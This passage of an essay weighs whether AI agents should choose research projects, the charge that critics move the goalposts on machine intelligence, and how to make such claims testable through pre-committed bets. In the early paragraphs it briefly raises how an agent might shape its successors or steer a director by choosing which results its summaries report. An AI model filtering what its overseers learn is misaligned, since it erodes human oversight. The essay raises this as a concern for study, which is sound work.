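The laboratories may just as well have kept the decision for themselves as a matter of policy. Organisations don't usually let their most brilliant new employee set the budget, because whoever sets it needs the authority to do so and must answer for the result. Even if an agent chose better than they did, AI companies would have a further reason to be careful, because an agent that decides what its successors will be like could do damage that is hard to undo.

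The finding doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It also covers early 2026, before the models that did best on tests of choosing experiments came out, and finding no evidence of a practice is weaker than finding evidence against it. Even when people formally set the agenda, agents could influence it. For example, if a research director reads only an agent's summary of last month's results, the agent has chosen which results the director learns about.

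The laboratories could find out more by asking agents for a recommendation each time they choose a project, and keeping it sealed until the results are in. They would also have to fund some projects that only the agents recommended, because otherwise nobody would learn how those projects turn out. If the agents' choices did about as well as the directors', the explanation would have to be policy.

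### The charge of moving the goalposts

For decades, critics said that machines weren't really intelligent because they could not play chess, hold a conversation or prove deep theorems. Machines have now done all three, and the critics say that what matters is choosing which theorems to prove. An obvious suspicion is that they changed the test because machines passed the earlier ones. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine reaches an ability they had thought uniquely human.

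There is a lot of evidence for the charge. Chess mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine would pass if a judge exchanging messages with it could not tell it from a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed such a test in 2025, and the result got little news coverage. A friend of the article's author suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. If critics in 1995 would have accepted what machines can do now, critics in 2026 should explain why they don't.

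Critics sometimes have a good reason to drop a test after a machine passes it. People had thought that playing chess at the highest level required broad intelligence, and Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, showed that they were wrong. It was then reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. It is harder to defend critics who think less of a test only because a machine passed it, without having learned anything about how. The chess argument is also harder to apply to the AI systems of 2026, since the same model can prove theorems, write programs and hold a conversation.

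Defenders of the new requirement can point out that the idea behind it is older than the AI of 2026, so it can't have begun as a retreat from that AI. Aristotle separated cleverness from practical wisdom, and Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi were studying problem finding in the 1960s. Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, as saying that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

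This answers only part of the charge. A field's old writings contain many ideals, and critics could always pick one that machines haven't reached yet. Doğan's point about publication lists also counts against the defence, because mathematicians gave most of their jobs and prizes to people who proved theorems, and began to insist collectively on the difference only when machines could prove theorems too.

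Litt advises against reshaping institutions around the current limits of AI, because models improve much faster than universities change. AI systems are arguably still worse than mathematicians at asking questions and building theories, but they might catch up before universities have begun to reward those skills. The advice applies equally to definitions of intelligence. Anyone who says that intelligence is choosing standards *because* machines can't yet do it will probably need another definition soon.

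AI companies can also change the standard, and they sometimes have more money at stake. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products lasts until the panel verifies such a claim. To do that, the panel will have to decide what "artificial general intelligence" means.

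### How to make the claim testable

Litt has shown how to avoid the charge of changing the test. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, a discussion in March 2025 led Litt to bet that AI would not be able to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Litt had conceded by August 2026, though people can still argue about what the result means.

Someone who thinks that machines can't choose standards well could do the same by committing to five things in advance:

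- which kind of choice the claim covers: a proxy, another person's unstated aim, a problem or a final end
- what the system and a group of people will each have to choose, with the same information and resources
- who will judge the results, when, and by what measure
- what result would show that the system chooses as well as the people
- what the critic will then accept about the system's intelligence.

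The first commitment prevents a critic from switching to another kind of choice once a machine succeeds at the original one. Kanke, for instance, recommends measuring the ability to take a paper's obvious next step separately from the ability to propose new research. A critic who had bet only that machines couldn't take good next steps should admit defeat if one did, even if it had no original ideas. The second commitment prevents the critic from holding the machine to an ideal that most people would fail to meet.

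For example, a critic might predict that a panel of 20 researchers will choose better problems than any AI system. Each side could name ten problems in the same field, and separate teams could work on all of them without knowing who had proposed which. The critic could agree to accept the result on a named measure after three years. Defenders of benchmarks should likewise agree that if the models with the best general scores choose no better than much weaker ones, they will stop expecting this ability to improve along with the others.

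No bet of this kind could settle whether a machine chose the right final end, because the two sides might disagree about what would count as winning. Critics who care mainly about final ends may be claiming that people should decide what AI is for, however well machines could decide it. Better scores can't refute that claim about authority, but these critics shouldn't present it as a prediction about what machines will be unable to do.
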